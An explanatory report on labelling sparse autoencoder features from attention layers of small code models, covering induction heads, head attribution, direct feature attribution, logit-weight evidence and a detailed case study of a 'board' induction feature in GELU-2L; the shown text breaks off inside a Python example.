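# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features in attention heads of code models

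## Attention heads, sparse autoencoders and the small models trained on code

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then label the features in plain language, such as "an underscore comes next in this variable name". This report covers features from the attention heads of code models. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier text to the current position, and code models are language models trained partly or wholly on source code. Attention heads are best known for a kind of copying called induction, and a copying feature is fairly easy to label and check. Other features of the same heads do not follow the copying pattern, and it is less obvious what would count as good evidence for their labels.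 Most of the direct evidence comes from very small models trained on a mix of 80% web text and 20% Python.

### From tokens to a prediction

These language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or stretches of white space. In code, the name `max_depth` may become three tokens, "max", "_" and "depth". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that if the tokenizer merges runs of spaces, a single token can show how far a line is indented.

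The model turns each token into a vector, which in the small code models is a list of 512 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. The stream then passes through a series of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, made of several heads that work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, which researchers call "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier parts added.

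After the last layer, a matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at each position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry. TransformerLens, an open-source library that many of these studies use, returns the logits for every position. Exponentiating the logits at a position and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities for the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss. Researchers also use the loss to measure how much worse the predictions get when they delete a component and run the model again.

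### What one head computes

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into a few steps.

1. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position up to and including it. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern. They fix how much the head takes from each position.
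2. It computes a value vector at each of those positions, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
3. It adds up the value vectors according to the weights: $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream with an output matrix, $W_O z_i$, and adds that to the stream.

The autoencoders work on the vector $z$, which Elhage and colleagues write as $r$. In a model with a 512-number stream and eight heads, each head has a $z$ of 64 numbers.

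An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. All the non-linearity is in the attention pattern. If we hold the pattern fixed, the head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and the layer's output is a sum over heads. Researchers can therefore split a feature's activation into contributions from each head or each earlier token, a method called direct feature attribution.

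### Induction, and where it stops

Suppose a Python file contains these lines, and the model has to continue the second.

```python
max_depth = 5
if level > max_
```

Suppose a prompt ends in the token "_", and an earlier "_" was followed by "depth". An attention head that attends to the earlier "depth" and raises its logit is doing induction. In induction, the model predicts B when A appears again after an earlier "A B". Variable names recur often in code, so there are many opportunities for induction.

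The mechanism needs two layers. In the first, a head that always attends to the previous token writes information about that token into the current position. The position of "depth" now records that an underscore came before it. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this information and its query from the current token, so the query for "_" matches the key at "depth". The value and output matrices then copy "depth" into the prediction. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token in the text and has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues checked this account on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which words follow which don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

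If the file also contains a name such as `min_size`, matching "_" alone leaves two candidates, "depth" and "size", while matching "max" and "_" together leaves only "depth". Heads differ in how many tokens they need to match. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's twelve-layer model from 2019, by measuring the average attention each paid to the token that induction would predict. On repeated random text, head 5.1's average was under 0.3 when only one token matched and over 0.7 when two or more did, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 with one. They then took real examples of longer matches and broke them by replacing the token further back with a random one. Head 5.1's average fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

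*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) defines induction by the same A-B pattern but also lets A match loosely. One head it describes in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The head matches the words by their vowel sound and copies the line break. A test that looks for a repeated token would not count this as induction. The definition of induction is therefore partly a matter of convention, and a claim that a feature is not induction is only as reliable as the test used to support it.

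Attention heads also do many things that no version of the A-B pattern covers. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in models with a single attention layer. The heads there implement skip-trigrams, in which one token somewhere earlier and another at the current position raise or lower the odds of a third. Many skip-trigrams are a cruder form of copying, which repeats an earlier token wherever it would be plausible, whether or not the current token preceded it before. A non-induction feature is a feature written by a head whose behaviour does not follow the A-B pattern, though that head may well be known for induction.

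### Why neurons and heads make poor units

Interpreting a network one component at a time mostly fails because single components tend to be polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, but the interference is limited because only a few features are active at once.

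Training on next-token loss directly rewards neurons for having mixed roles, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly over three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$.

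Attention heads share this problem with neurons and have others of their own. A neuron gives one number per token, whereas a head moves a vector with many dimensions, and its behaviour depends on pairs of positions across the whole text. Luger and colleagues also describe a head as composing two different circuits, one for where to attend and one for what to move. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten autoencoder features most strongly tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

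That figure depends on human judgement of what counts as "related", and on the autoencoder having found the right features. But Kissane and colleagues checked one head without using an autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits from earlier in a text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and to complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. They built a separate set of prompts for each task and deleted each head of layer 10 in turn. Deleting 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This is only one head out of 144, but the two tasks are unrelated, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a feature.

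Researchers can also count too many roles for a head. Luger and colleagues re-examined a Haiku head that earlier work had tied to multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that it has a single, more general role, which is to repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, but they are not fully convinced. The number of roles a head has depends on how abstractly we describe them.

A role can also be split across heads. Several heads can each supply part of the same feature, so someone who examines them one at a time would see only fragments of it.

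### The autoencoder on an attention layer

Kissane and colleagues take the $z$ vectors of all heads in a layer and join them end to end into one long vector, $z_{\text{cat}}$. The autoencoder splits that vector up:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $d_i$ is a unit vector that stays the same for every input. Each $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token and is never negative. The constant vector $b$ is a bias, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes each feature's activation by taking a weighted sum of the input, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero.

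Training follows the method of Bricken and colleagues and minimises the squared size of $\varepsilon$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every token, and none would mean much. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so only a few are active at a time. The directions $d_i$ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

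For the two-layer code model GELU-2L, the dictionary has 16,384 features for a $z_{\text{cat}}$ of 512 numbers, or 32 features per dimension. The autoencoder is trained only on $z_{\text{cat}}$ vectors, without using the model's predictions, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the next token, that is separate evidence that the feature is real. Bricken and colleagues make this point about their own features. It matters for labels because a feature could otherwise reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use.

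The autoencoder is trained on $z_{\text{cat}}$, rather than on the layer output that the rest of the model receives, because $z_{\text{cat}}$ keeps each head in its own slice, while the output sums the heads together. One can cut a feature's direction into the same slices and measure how much of it lies in each head, which gives a head attribution score. The output is $W_O z_{\text{cat}}$, a linear map of the same vector, and Kissane and colleagues expect the same features in either place. This isn't guaranteed, because squared error weights directions differently before and after the map.

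Training one autoencoder per head would also keep the heads separate, but it would split any feature that several heads write jointly. Training on the whole layer keeps such features intact. Neither choice captures the attention pattern. The features describe the information the heads have gathered, and Kissane and colleagues list why a head attended where it did among the things they leave unexplained.

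### Measuring the autoencoder

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for about 20. Having fewer active features makes the activations easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse.

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts when the reconstruction replaces the real activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

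Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction (without $\varepsilon$) in place of the layer's activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with those activations set to zero. If the ordinary loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.5 with zeros and to 3.1 with the autoencoder, the autoencoder has recovered 80%, the level Kissane and colleagues aimed for.

The percentage makes reconstructions look better than they are because it compares them with setting a whole layer to zero, which is a severe baseline. The worse the model does without the layer, the better any reconstruction looks by comparison. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the raw losses as well. The score is also an average over tokens. If the test text has the same mixture as the training text, four tokens in five come from web pages, so the score can be good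 even if Python is reconstructed poorly.

Kissane and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates in 100,000 inputs. They leave dead features out when they report the share of features a person can interpret, so that share describes only the live part of the dictionary. During training, they periodically reset features that rarely activate, to keep the number of dead features down.

### The small models

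Work on code repeatedly uses three public toy models from a family made for interpretability research, GELU-1L, GELU-2L and attn-only-4l. Nanda released the weights of GELU-2L as *GELU_2L512W_C4_Code*. Most of the model's documentation is in that name, which indicates MLPs with the GELU activation function, two layers, a residual stream 512 numbers wide, and training data from code and C4, a large collection of web text. GELU-1L has the same design but only one layer. Both have eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The third model, attn-only-4l, has four layers of attention heads, no MLPs and the same width of 512.

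All three models were trained on about 22 billion tokens, 80% from C4 and 20% Python, so they are code models only in a loose sense. They saw roughly four billion tokens of Python, enough to learn indentation, brackets and naming habits, but they are not useful for writing programs. The autoencoder for GELU-2L was trained on the same mixture in stretches of 128 tokens, perhaps a dozen lines of Python, so it had little chance to learn features that track something across a long file.

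Layers are numbered from zero, so the two layers of GELU-2L are layer 0 and layer 1, and head 1.6 is head 6 of the second and last layer. After the heads in layer 1 write to the residual stream, only one MLP, a rescaling step and the matrix $W_U$ remain. We can therefore estimate roughly which next tokens a feature makes more or less likely by multiplying its direction $d_i$ by the output matrix $W_O$ and then by $W_U$, giving $W_U W_O d_i$. The main thing this leaves out is the feature's effect through the final MLP.

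In GPT-2 Small, ten more layers follow layer 1, so a layer 1 feature may matter mainly through how later heads and MLPs use it. The same multiplication is therefore much weaker evidence of the feature's role. Bricken and colleagues, who worked with a one-layer model, recognized that the nearly direct path from feature to logits made their features easy to study but also made their results less certain to carry over to deeper models.

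## How a feature gets its label: activating examples, next-token effects and source heads

Training an autoencoder gives each feature a direction and an index number, but no label. Researchers work out a label from a dashboard, a page that collects the evidence about one feature. Bricken and colleagues published dashboards for the features of their one-layer model, showing examples of the text that activates each feature and the next tokens it makes more likely. Kissane and colleagues adapted these dashboards to attention layers, where researchers can also check which heads and earlier tokens produced an activation.

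### The labelling procedure

Kissane and colleagues rate a feature in roughly these steps.

1. They set it aside if it is dead.
2. They read the 20 snippets of text on which it fires most strongly and look for a pattern.
3. They read more snippets, sampled at random from weaker ranges of activation, to see whether the pattern holds there too.
4. They list the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most, according to $W_U W_O d_i$.
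5. They look at which earlier tokens contributed most to the activation in each top snippet, and at how much of the feature's direction lies in each head.
6. They count the feature as interpretable only if they find one clear explanation for its behaviour.

In an invented example, a feature in a small code model has 20 top snippets that all stop at an open bracket in Python, as do the weaker ones. The tokens it raises most include "self", "x" and "name". The main source token in every snippet is "def", the Python keyword that begins a function definition. "The open bracket of a function definition, with a parameter name next" is therefore a better label than "open bracket", which would also fit the snippets and the raised tokens. If some of the weaker snippets stopped at commas in English prose, the raters would have to find an explanation that also covered those or reject the feature.

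The bar is fairly high because the pattern has to run through all 20 top snippets and the weaker ones. The raters judge how closely the token lists and source tokens must fit. For GELU-2L, two authors looked at 30 random live features from layer 1 and found 25 (83%) interpretable. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 94%. The raters also worked together, so there is no measure of how often two people would reach the same verdict separately. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions. A rater can be overconfident about a feature that is really polysemantic, or can miss a pattern too abstract to spot on a dashboard.

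The 83% is also the share of features that seemed to have a clear explanation. Measuring how well a particular label predicts the feature's behaviour on new text requires separate tests.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Labelling a feature from only its top 20 snippets can be misleading, though it is quicker and many earlier studies of neurons did something like it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports which sentences most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. The top sentences from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have been confident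 in their label for the neuron, but each collection would have led to a different label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there is no reason to think the model uses. Each neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

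This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Different collections of text also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection have little in common with those furthest along the same direction in another. A shared pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that pattern.

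Autoencoder features should suffer less from this than neurons in BERT, because they are zero on most tokens and a researcher can sample from everything that activates them. But their highest activations can still be unrepresentative. Suppose a feature with a maximum activation of 10 fires above 8 on closing brackets in Python and between 2 and 5 on closing quotation marks in English dialogue, and the quotation marks are ten times as common in the data as the brackets. The top 20 snippets would all be brackets, and a label based on them would miss most of what the feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues say that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one role if you read only the top examples.

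To address this, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. An annotator, who did not know whether an example came from a feature or a neuron, then scored each interval against one overall hypothesis. Kissane and colleagues similarly add random snippets from weaker ranges. In the invented example above, this sampling would quickly reveal the quotation marks.

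Sampling across activation strengths also shows that even good features are less specific when they activate weakly. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens on which its activation was above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. How much this matters depends on how much the weak activations change the model's predictions. In a model's last layer, a feature adds to the logits in proportion to its activation, so its effect on the odds grows exponentially. If an activation of 1 doubles the odds of a closing bracket against a comma, an activation of 4 multiplies them by 16. A label that holds only for strong activations can therefore cover most of the large effects on predictions, though weak activations may be far more common. For the Arabic feature, most of the total activation, summed over all tokens, came from Arabic text.

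Sampling more widely within one corpus does not overcome the limits of that corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets. For the small code models, an obvious first step is to read the Python snippets and the web snippets separately. Even then, if all the code in the data is Python, a reader cannot tell from the snippets whether a feature represents function definitions in Python or function definitions in general.

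### Which heads write a feature

Write $d_{i,k}$ for the slice of a feature's direction $d_i$ that belongs to head $k$. Kissane and colleagues define the head attribution score as the length of one slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all of them:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has two heads and a feature's slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6. The scores are 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57 for head 1 and 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43 for head 2. Both heads seem to contribute to the feature, head 1 somewhat more than head 2.

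The score uses lengths rather than squared lengths, so in a layer with many heads, even a feature concentrated in one head can score well below 1. Suppose a feature in an eight-head layer has a slice of length 0.95 for one head, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven. The main slice holds 90% of the direction's squared length, but the other slices have length 0.118 each, or 0.83 in total, so the main head scores only 0.53. A score of 0.6 in such a layer therefore means that one head dominates, while a feature spread evenly over all eight heads would score 0.125 for each.

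Researchers can also use the score to rank features by how strongly they belong to a given head. Kissane and colleagues warn that a short ranking can produce an illusion much like the one from top examples. If one of a head's several roles dominates its top ten features, the head will appear to have only that role. Unrelated features near the top of the list are good evidence that a head has several roles, but finding only related ones is weak evidence that it has one.

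The attribution score depends only on the decoder's weights, so it is the same for every input. To find out which heads made a feature fire on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues turn to the encoder. Its weights for feature $i$ also come in slices, $w_{i,k}$, and the activation before any negative result becomes zero is a sum over heads:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k}^\top z_k + \beta_i, \qquad f_i = \max(0, f_i^{\text{pre}})$$

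Each term $w_{i,k}^\top z_k$ is the direct feature attribution, or DFA, of head $k$. The constant $\beta_i$ collects the autoencoder's biases. Kissane and colleagues leave it out of their formula for brevity, but it is needed to calculate the actual activation from the heads' contributions.

Suppose the feature with slices of 0.8 and 0.6 has a bias of −0.5, and on some token head 1 contributes +2.1 and head 2 contributes −0.4. The activation is 2.1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.2. Head 2 has 43% of the decoder's norm, but it lowers the activation on this token. If it had contributed −1.7, the sum would have been −0.1 and the feature would not have fired.

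A head can have a high attribution score for a feature and still contribute negatively to it, because the two measures use different weights. The score uses the direction that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature fires, while DFA applies the weights that determine whether the feature fires to the heads' outputs on one token. Showing that a head generally produces a feature requires adding up DFA over many tokens. Kissane and colleagues did this over 10 million tokens for a GELU-2L feature that fires in questions beginning with "Which", and found that three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

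### Which earlier tokens supply it

DFA can go one step further back. Because $z$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, a head's contribution to a feature splits up by position as well. If the current position is $t$, then

$$w_{i,k}^\top z_k = \sum_{s \le t} A^{(k)}_{ts}\; w_{i,k}^\top v^{(k)}_s$$

where $A^{(k)}_{ts}$ is the attention that head $k$ pays from position $t$ to position $s$, and $v^{(k)}_s$ is the value vector at $s$. Say the activation of 1.2 occurred on the open bracket of this line:

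```python
def area(width, height):
```

Head 1's +2.1 might consist of +1.7 from "def", +0.3 from "area" and +0.1 from the bracket. These numbers are more useful than the attention pattern alone, because a head can attend heavily to a token that contributes almost nothing to the feature. This happens when the token's value vector is unrelated to the feature.

DFA by source position treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it does not explain why the head attended to "def". The value vector at a position may also carry information about other tokens. By layer 1, the vector at "area" may already encode that "def" came just before it, so a large contribution from "area" might have little to do with the word "area".

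Source tokens are the most direct way to tell whether a feature follows the induction pattern. When an induction feature fires on a token A, the main source should be a token B that followed an earlier A, and the feature should raise the logit of B. Other attention features depart from this pattern in different ways. In layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found many features that fire on repeated tokens, but their source is the earlier copy of the token, not the token after it. A feature in layer 9 fires in numbered sequences. In one example, its source is "16" and it raises the logit of "17", a token that need not have occurred before. The "Which" feature in GELU-2L has the word "Which" as its main source and raises the logit of the question mark. "Which" source tokens explain over half the variance in its activation, and over 95% when the activation is above 2.

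An induction feature and a feature for repeated tokens could easily activate on similar text, such as a snippet that ends at the second occurrence of a word. Only their source heads and next-token effects would distinguish them.

### What a feature does to the next token

The product $W_U W_O d_i$ gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, called the feature's logit weight for that token. Only the differences between these weights matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues therefore shift the weights so that their median is zero.

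Most logit weights near zero seem to mean nothing. Bricken and colleagues compared a pair of features from two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Both features fire on abbreviations for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The only token with a high weight in both is the full stop that comes next in the citation, and the other weights are noise from overlapping directions. Raters therefore look only at the ends of the list.

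Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that many neurons fall into a few types according to the shape of their logit weights. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, looked for the same types among autoencoder features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by $W_U$ to show which tokens it makes more likely. Both studies use the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the weights, skew, which measures whether one tail is longer than the other, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

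| Next-token role | Shape of the logit weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes one token or a small set | A few extreme values, so high kurtosis, with a low standard deviation | Closing brackets or closing quotation marks (Bloom and Lin) |
| Promotes a class of tokens | A longer right tail | Whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years (Gurnee and colleagues) |
| Suppresses tokens | A longer left tail | Tokens that contain an open parenthesis (Gurnee and colleagues) |
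| Splits the vocabulary | A wide spread, often with two humps | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others (Gurnee and colleagues) |

The boundaries between these feature types are not sharp. Bloom and Lin give no exact thresholds and suspect that their suppression features may be vocabulary-splitting features that act in narrower contexts.

In code, a feature that separates tokens by leading space could easily get the wrong label. After an open bracket or an underscore in Python, the next token usually has no leading space. A feature that raises every such token would put fragments of variable names high on its list, and a rater who saw only the top ten might write "a variable name comes next". The rater would have to check whether other tokens without a leading space had gone up by the same amount.

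Bloom and Lin describe a feature whose top tokens suggested too narrow a label. Those tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, but a plot of the full set of weights showed that the feature raised many kinds of tokens in capitals. It also helped the model's predictions before capitalised tokens of other lengths. They found the feature with a test borrowed from genetics. They choose a set of tokens in advance, such as "all capitals", and go down the feature's ranked list from the top. A running total goes up at each token in the set and down at each token outside it, so a set that clusters near the top gets a high score.

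The method depends on someone choosing the right set of tokens. Closing punctuation is easy to list, but identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) are much harder, because almost any fragment of a word can be part of a Python name. High scores can also mislead. One feature scored highly for boys' names, but the tokens it raised most were not the common names in the set, and it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". Bloom and Lin concluded that the feature was about gender but probably didn't promote names.

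### How far the logit weights can be trusted

The logit weights describe a feature's direct effect on the logits. Even for their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues list three ways the weights could exaggerate the feature's importance. The weights could be too small to matter at the activations that occur. The feature might fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. Layer normalisation, the final rescaling step, might not behave like its linear approximation. To rule these out for the Arabic feature, they ablated it by setting its activation to zero and rerunning the rest of the model. The predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, as the logit weights implied.

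Both the final MLP and the rescaling step complicate the next-token effects of attention features in the last layer of GELU-2L. In the last layer of attn-only-4l, only the rescaling does. Rescaling usually matters little, but Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model that acts mainly through it. The neuron has one of the largest weight norms in that layer, yet its logit weights vary less than those of any other neuron in the model. When they forced its activation up, the rescaling step shrank the rest of the vector. This made the token probabilities more even but hardly changed their ranking, so the neuron seems to control how confident the model is. A rater could not have identified this effect from a list of raised and lowered tokens alone.

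Logit weights are weaker evidence in the early layers of a deep model. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with a clear class of promoted tokens become common only after about the middle of the network, and that suppression neurons predominate near the very end. The pattern was the same in five GPT-2 Medium models with different random seeds and largely the same in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, likewise found that descriptions based on logit weights capture a feature's effect on generated text better in later layers than in early ones. An unreadable list of tokens therefore counts against a label in a model's last layer, but is little evidence against one in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small.

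One way around this is to change the feature and run the whole model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fix a feature at a high value on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and record which logits change most on average, which includes effects through later layers. But the feature would normally be inactive on most random prompts, and later layers may respond differently there than in the contexts where it fires. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) instead extends the logit lens to include indirect effects, which arise when later modules process the feature. It reports coherent sets of tokens for features that are unreadable with the ordinary logit lens.

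### Should a label describe inputs or outputs?

The invented feature on the bracket of a function definition could reasonably be labelled "open bracket", which describes its input, or "an argument name comes next", which describes its output. The two labels usually agree on ordinary Python, so choosing between them requires cases where they predict different activations. An argument name also follows a comma inside the brackets, and an open bracket in English prose has no argument name after it. If the feature fires on the comma but does not fire on the bracket in prose, the output label is better. If it fires on every bracket and never on the comma, "open bracket" better describes when it fires, regardless of its effect on the logits.

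Bricken and colleagues say that every feature they found in their one-layer model can be interpreted both by the inputs that activate it and by the tokens it makes more likely. One feature fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and makes words such as "denominator" more likely. It also fires on words such as "special" and "this". These words are an odd input category, but the grouping makes sense if the feature's role is to predict the rest of a noun phrase in mathematics. Output effects also help explain why one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the". The "the" feature for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while the one for abstract algebra makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. Each feature changes the prediction differently and fires in contexts where that change is useful.

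This argument is strongest for features close to the output. A feature in an earlier layer may not correspond to any set of next tokens, in which case a description of what activates it may be more informative.

When a feature suppresses a token, a label based only on the feature's inputs can get even the sign of its effect wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons which suppress year tokens fire far more often when the next token is a year. Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct an overconfident prediction. Someone who read only the activating text would conclude that the neurons predict years. Kissane and colleagues describe similarly misleading attention features in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. An earlier token activates the feature, as in copying, but the feature then lowers that token's logit.

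Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the two kinds of description on thousands of features and neurons from four models. A language model wrote descriptions from activating examples, logit weights or the changes caused by fixing a feature at a high value. To test a description against inputs, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. To test it against outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

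Descriptions from activating examples generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For residual-stream features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for descriptions from logit weights. Descriptions that combined all the evidence usually did best on both tests. The difference on the output test is modest, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call that test fairly noisy. They tested only neurons and features from MLP layers and the residual stream, so the result is at most suggestive for attention features.

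They then compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, all of which had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, the input and output descriptions were similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So in more than half the cases, a label based on only the input or only the output would have left something out or described the feature differently.

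Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features from weights alone and check the results by ablation. They object that labelling features from activation patterns assumes every feature has a meaning, when some may have a computational role that comes from the autoencoder's training objective.

Output evidence can also help where there are no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that an online database listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens and descriptions on their output side. They activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Most responded to a prompt containing just a start marker and one token, so the result is better evidence of gaps in the original data than of what the features do in normal text. Raters who drop dead features in the first step may therefore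 be dropping some that a different corpus would have activated.

A description made of output tokens doesn't help with features that the vocabulary can't express, such as the position-tracking features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention. In code, a feature might track how many brackets are still open. Its logit weights could show that it makes closing brackets more likely, but a rater would need examples with one, two and three open brackets to discover that it counts them.

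## A feature that predicts "board": the fullest evidence for a label

The best-supported label in the small code models is "'board' is next by induction", for a feature in layer 1 of GELU-2L. If a text has already mentioned a motherboard, the feature should fire on the next "mother" and make "board" more likely. Kissane and colleagues tested when the feature fires, how it changes the prediction and which components produce it. Although the feature has little to do with code, these tests are a useful standard for judging the labels of features that don't follow the induction pattern.

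### The autoencoder

Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda first described the feature in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), a post that came out of a two-week research sprint. They trained the autoencoder overnight on a single GPU, using about two billion tokens. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 12 are active on an average token, and it recovers about 87% of the loss. Both figures are better than the team's usual targets of 20 active features and 80%.

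About 24% of the features are dead, which leaves roughly 12,450 live ones. That share is not unusual for an attention layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that between 15% and 94% of features were dead in three attention layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, dictionary size and L0. The shares were consistently much lower in the residual stream. The paper links the difference to the low effective dimension of attention outputs, meaning that they vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

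The researchers then looked at the first 50 features in the dictionary and judged 82% of the 38 live ones interpretable. They later found almost the same rate, 83%, in a sample of 30, but members of the same team did the rating both times.

### When the feature fires

The dashboard for the "board" feature showed that the feature fired on repeated tokens, that it raised "board" more than any other token, and that a large part of its direction lay in the slice for head 1.6, an induction head. From this, the researchers guessed that the feature fires on the second A in texts of the form "A board … A".

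To test this on far more text than they could read, they wrote a proxy, a simple program that marks every token where the feature should fire if the label is correct. It looks for exact "board" induction and some looser matches. The proxy marks almost every token where the feature fires strongly. At weaker activations there are many false positives, where the feature fires on tokens the proxy doesn't mark.

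Kissane and colleagues suggest three reasons for the false positives. When they read the medium-strength examples, they found that some were loose "board" induction that the proxy had missed. The dictionary may also be too small. The model's vocabulary alone has about three times as many tokens as the dictionary has features, so the autoencoder may have to build a missing feature out of several others, including this one. Finally, if the model stores features in overlapping directions, some weak interference is normal. Only the first reason comes from looking at the false positives themselves, and the other two could explain weak false positives for almost any feature.

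Even so, Kissane and colleagues found that most of the feature's total activation came from "board" induction, much as most of the Arabic feature's activation came from Arabic text.

They also looked for misses. In a million tokens, there were 68 on which the proxy fired and the feature didn't. They read all 68 and concluded that the text technically fitted the pattern each time, but that "board" was clearly not what should come next. Often there was a stronger case of induction for some other token. One of the two examples they show is Python code, which begins like this:

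```python
("boardUpdate", self.__onBoardUpdate)
self.connection.om.connect("onChallengeAdd", self.__onChallengeAdd)
self.connection.om.connect("onOfferAdd", self.__onOfferAdd)
```

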